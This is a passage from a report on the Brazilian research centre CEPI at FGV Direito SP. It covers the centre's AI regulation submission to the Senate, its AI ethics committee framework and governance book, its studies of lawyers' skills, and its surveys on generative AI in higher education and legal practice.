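Teamwork caused more trouble than the teachers had expected. Group members communicated badly, divided the work unequally and found it hard to press each other to do their share. The teachers responded with exercises on shared leadership and communication throughout the semester. By the end, the students were more aware of the problems of group work and were thinking of their own ways to reduce them. This awareness is useful for future lawyers who will work with engineers, but it is not enough to support the results section's claim that the groups worked better together. The school was satisfied enough to make LabTech a permanent part of its curriculum, with a different technology project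 planned for each edition.

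## CEPI's later work on digital education and artificial intelligence

CEPI's first study of legal work dealt mainly with software that stores, sorts and assembles documents. By 2022 the centre was also working on how Brazil should regulate artificial intelligence, and by 2024 on how universities should respond to generative AI. It also continued to study lawyers' skills and teaching.

| Date | Work | Form | Mainly about AI? |
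|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Comments to the Senate on AI law | Written submission | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | Lawyers' skills | Survey of 400 firms | No |
| 2023 | AI ethics committees | Framework for organisations | Yes |
| 2023 | AI ethics and governance | Edited volume | Yes |
| 2023 or later | Legal operations teams | Study of firms and legal departments | No |
| 2024 | Trends in higher education | Study of nine trends | No |
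| 2024 | Open dialogue in universities | Review of cases and literature | No |
| 2024–2025 | AI and higher education | Literature review, with later phases planned | Yes |
| 2026 | Generative AI in law | Survey of legal professionals | Yes |

In 2018 AI was one kind of software among several, but it is now the main subject of five of these nine pieces of work. The centre's purpose has changed less. Its research is still meant to guide the school's teaching, and FGV Direito SP still lists LabDoc, the centre's human rights teaching laboratory, as a current project.

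### Advice to the Senate

In June 2022, CEPI and IP.rec, a law and technology research institute in Recife, sent written comments to a commission of jurists that was preparing an AI bill for the Senate. The bill was meant to replace earlier proposals such as PL 21-A/2020, which consisted largely of general principles. Feferbaum and Alexandre Pacheco da Silva coordinated CEPI's contribution. Their team of eight included Guilherme Forma Klafke, who later wrote the project-based learning guide with Feferbaum. According to the Gunda Werner Institute's *Guilherme Klafke, PhD*, he is a project leader at CEPI and has a doctorate in constitutional law from the University of São Paulo.

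The *Contribuição Conjunta à Comissão de Juristas sobre a Proposta de Regulamentação* (2022), by IP.rec and CEPI FGV Direito SP, warned against passing an AI law merely to have one. The two organisations thought courts could resolve most conflicts between an AI law and existing statutes, though perhaps slowly, so a special law should concentrate on real gaps. They also objected to PL 21-A/2020's emphasis on the benefits of AI. In their view, speed and efficiency don't by themselves justify an AI system, and whoever uses one should be able to prove that it helps.

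Their main proposals were:

- The law should not make victims prove that a company was at fault before it has to pay for harm.
- Human review should cover a system's whole life, including its data. In high-risk uses, such as health care, an operator must be able to step in and change a decision.
- AI developers, and organisations whose AI-based decisions seriously affect people, should have to create ethics committees with a diverse membership, possibly including outsiders.
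- Organisations should assess a system's social, environmental and health effects before, during and after its use. They should also keep records of how they reduced the risks, for at least two years.
- Trade secrets should not excuse a lack of transparency.

They were most worried about policing. They wrote that facial recognition had repeatedly led to wrongful arrests and convictions, above all of Black people and other historically disadvantaged groups. They asked the commission to treat its use by the police and the criminal courts as at least high-risk. They mentioned that such harms had led others to ban the technology, but did not ask for a ban themselves.

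The document is less consistent on liability. It rejects fault-based liability in every case, but accepts that test versions might be exempt from the strict liability of consumer law if a company develops them in a regulatory sandbox, where a regulator relaxes some rules for an experiment. This leaves it unclear which kind of liability would apply if a test version harmed someone. The submission also has no estimate of what all these duties would cost a small developer.

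The commission's work led to PL 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill was still before Congress in 2026, according to AcademicJobs' *A Revolução da IA Generativa no Setor Jurídico Brasileiro*. The Senate's text bases obligations on an AI system's level of risk and requires transparency about the content used in training. Sector regulators keep their roles, and the national data protection authority, the ANPD, coordinates them.

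CEPI and IP.rec had also wanted rules graded by risk and adapted to each sector, and had suggested expanding the ANPD as one way to avoid creating a new regulator. The similarity to the bill doesn't show that they influenced it, since risk-based rules already had many supporters, including in the European Union. Their comments predate PL 2338/2023, so they are not an endorsement of it either.

### Ethics committees and a book on governance

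CEPI also developed a framework for organisations that want to set up ethics committees to evaluate AI projects. In *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence in companies are central themes*, FGV announced an event to present and discuss the framework on 16 and 17 March, almost certainly in 2023. Feferbaum, Klafke and Alexandre Zavaglia Coelho, another project leader at the centre, were to present it. João Luiz Becker, who teaches technology and data science at FGV's business school, was to respond.

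The other speakers included staff from Google, Meta, IBM, the São Paulo stock exchange and the health company Dasa, and academics such as the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale. This was a sensible choice of speakers for a framework that companies would have to adopt. But the programme had no speaker from a consumer group or a trade union, although CEPI had told the Senate that ethics committees needed social diversity.

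*Ética, Governança e Inteligência Artificial* ("Ethics, Governance and Artificial Intelligence") came out in 2023. Feferbaum edited it with Pacheco da Silva, Zavaglia Coelho and Ana Carolina Rodrigues Dias Silveira, who had worked on the Senate submission. *Resumo Ética, Governança e Inteligência Artificial*, by the training company Grupo Treinar, summarises the book chapter by chapter.

Feferbaum sets out her own argument in the first chapter, which she wrote with Pacheco da Silva. They begin with Latanya Sweeney, an American computer scientist who found that searches for her name brought up Google advertisements suggesting she had an arrest record. Such advertisements appeared more often with names common among Black Americans. Feferbaum and Pacheco da Silva consider this a foreseeable problem that people were slow to prevent. They argue that lawyers already have rules or analogies they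 can use for new technologies. They criticise the belief that each new technology is so unusual that the law has nothing to offer, which they call the fallacy of technological exceptionalism.

They still see a gap between moral principles and legislation, and propose to fill it with "technological governance", the policies, procedures and standards that an organisation adopts for its own technology. Their example is the car airbag. The belief that cars should protect their occupants is ethics, and the law that eventually made airbags compulsory is regulation. Governance came in between, when manufacturers tested and discussed airbags and began to install them voluntarily. Similarly, Google or the company behind the advertisements could have had a department or committee to look for harmful effects.

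The example makes the three terms clear, but it makes voluntary action by companies look too promising. Car buyers benefit from an airbag and can choose a model that has one. Sweeney wasn't the advertiser's customer, and most people in her position would never find out what others saw when searching for their names. Companies therefore have much less commercial reason to prevent this kind of harm.

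Two other chapters raise similar doubts. Dora Kaufman, a professor at PUC-SP, argues that general ethical principles and self-regulation by technology companies have not dealt with AI's harmful side effects. Lucas Maldonado Diz Latini, a CEPI researcher, and Aline Fuke Fachinetti note that self-regulation is quick and flexible but lacks force and may put private interests first, while state regulation has force but soon goes out of date. They recommend co-regulation, in which the state sets principles and requirements, companies write the detailed standards, and public authorities check and approve them. Feferbaum and Pacheco da Silva's proposal is compatible with this, because they describe governance as a layer between ethics and law, not a replacement for it. The compulsory committees in the 2022 submission would also have made governance less dependent on goodwill.

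The contributors disagree about whether algorithms should judge people. Ana Frazão argues that statistical methods can't handle questions of value, and that accuracy is not the same as justice. She also describes "organised irresponsibility", in which programmers don't feel responsible for results because other people use the system. Kaufman accepts that neural networks are opaque and find correlations without understanding causes, but she thinks they may still prove more impartial than human experts, who are themselves biased and inconsistent. However, a recruitment system at Amazon marked down women's CVs because it had learned from the records of a company that had mostly hired men.

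Much of the book's practical advice is about explanations. Lucas Costa dos Anjos wants companies to explain the criteria, logic and purpose of a decision in terms that suit the reader, whether a member of the public, a regulator or a researcher. He doesn't think they need to publish their source code. Eduardo Magrani and Paulo Rodrigo de Miranda start from the case of Ofqual, the British exam regulator, whose algorithm harmed students during the pandemic. They propose a right to reasonable inferences, which would let people understand and challenge both the data a system uses and the conclusions it draws about them. They find a basis for this in Brazil's general data protection law, which already provides for review of automated decisions.

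### Which skills lawyers still need

CEPI continued to study the legal profession alongside its work on AI. Its 2023 report on lawyers' skills described a new kind of professional, the legal innovation leader. CEPI then studied legal operations, the area of a legal team that runs its processes, data and technology so that lawyers can concentrate on legal work. CEPI noted that this was one of the main areas law firms had created in the previous five years, and set out to identify the opportunities and difficulties for firms and company legal departments. In 2018 CEPI had expected some lawyers to move into jobs that mixed law and technology, and legal operations is a good example.

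In their 2025 article, Feferbaum and Denise Andrade write that technical and theoretical knowledge is still essential, but that a successful career now depends equally on social skills and attitudes. They cite the World Economic Forum's survey of employers, in which leadership and social influence, and AI and big data, had all become more important since 2023. They take this as confirmation that technical skills are no longer enough. The rise of leadership fits that reading, but AI and big data are technical skills, so the results suggest that employers want more of both kinds.

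### Generative AI in university teaching

In 2024 CEPI began a project called "Artificial Intelligence and Higher Education" with FGV's pedagogical innovation hub, which Feferbaum coordinates. The researchers wanted to know which policies and ethical principles universities in Brazil and abroad had adopted for generative AI. FGV's *Experts debate generative AI’s growing impact on higher education* (2024) describes a meeting on 18 June at which they presented the first phase, a review of academic articles published since 2020. They planned to find out next how institutions were dealing with the technology in practice, and then to examine principles and guidelines for FGV and other universities.

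The following year, five researchers led by CEPI's Clio Nudel Radomysler published *Inteligência Artificial Generativa na Educação Judicial* (Radomysler, Araujo et al., 2025), an article from the centre's research on the subject. Feferbaum is not one of them, so the article's advice is the centre's work and not a statement of her views. The researchers searched Web of Science and Google Scholar for articles in English and Portuguese, selected 43 by title and abstract, and added recent reports from international organisations and research centres.

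The possible benefits they found include quick feedback, material suited to each student's level, and help for teachers in planning lessons. Students with disabilities could use automatic transcripts or have texts read aloud, and those who don't speak the language of instruction well could use translations. Some of the evidence is weak or concerns other technology. Georgia State University's system for finding students at risk of dropping out, for example, predicts outcomes from test scores and attendance records and isn't generative AI. The researchers also repeat the idea that software could adapt lessons to each student's learning style, although psychologists have found little evidence that this helps.

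Their list of risks is more convincing. Universities collect a great deal of personal data, sometimes including biometric data, and students or teachers may type confidential information into a chatbot. Universities should be able to explain how their systems reach decisions, and universities and their members should be open about when they use AI. Other risks include plagiarism, false information, discrimination, and unequal access to good tools. Teachers could lose control over their courses, find their work less valued and less secure, or end up with standardised lessons. Students could come to depend on the software and have less contact with other people.

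Radomysler and colleagues recommend clear institutional guidelines, changes to the curriculum, and training for teachers and students. They report that traditional forms of assessment may no longer work well. A student can now hand in a competent essay without doing the reasoning, which strengthens the school's case for grading the process as well as the finished work. LabTech's logbooks would also need some protection, because a chatbot can write a plausible account of a student's difficulties.

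The article's title refers to judicial education, but all the search terms concerned higher education in general. The researchers acknowledge this and note that the technology changes faster than the literature. The review therefore contains a useful list of questions for a law school, but little about how AI affects the training of judges.

### Work on higher education in general

Two other projects from 2024 show that CEPI still researched subjects other than AI. One studied nine trends in higher education, only one of which was a new role for technology. The other, *Abertura ao diálogo em universidades de referência* ("Openness to Dialogue in Leading Universities"), was the Lemann-funded project on which Andrade and Feferbaum based their 2025 article.

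For the dialogue project, the researchers traced recent conflicts, reviewed the academic evidence, and collected good practices and recommendations for universities in Brazil and the United States. Andrade and Feferbaum connect the project with two of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, one on education and the other on peace, justice and strong institutions. They argue that good education needs institutions committed to tolerance and equality.

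The two lines of research overlap. Radomysler and colleagues found less human contact among the dangers described in the literature on generative AI, and the dialogue project was about helping people with different views learn together. A seminar in which students have to listen and respond to each other addresses both concerns.

### Generative AI in legal practice

CEPI returned to technology in legal work with a survey it presented in May 2026. According to AcademicJobs, more than 1,800 people responded, including lawyers, judges, prosecutors, public defenders and legal operations managers. About 80% of legal professionals used generative AI very often. Among users, 76% used it to draft court filings and 59% for legal research. 84% of respondents said it saved them time. These figures are second-hand, and people who use AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

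In March 2026, several state sections of the Brazilian bar association published a separate survey with a similar result, carried out with the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro and the platform Trybe. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that 77% of the professionals surveyed used generative AI frequently. In CEPI's 2018 survey, only 44% of respondents had used software, mostly for basic tasks. The 2018 questionnaire went to firms and the later ones to individuals, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but that difference alone can't explain such a large change.

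The bar association's survey also found that 41% used these tools through personal accounts, without their organisation's knowledge or consent. This is a problem for the kind of governance that Feferbaum and her colleagues recommend, because an ethics committee can't review tools it doesn't know about. Firms would also need to set rules for individual lawyers and provide approved tools good enough that people don't turn to their personal accounts, particularly since a filing may contain a client's confidential information.

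Courts have a similar difficulty. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, December 2026) reported National Justice Council data showing that judges' use of AI had risen sharply, but that only 5.5% of judges systematically disclosed it. People who lose a case and don't know that the judge used AI can hardly ask for an explanation of its part in the decision, or for a human review of the decision.
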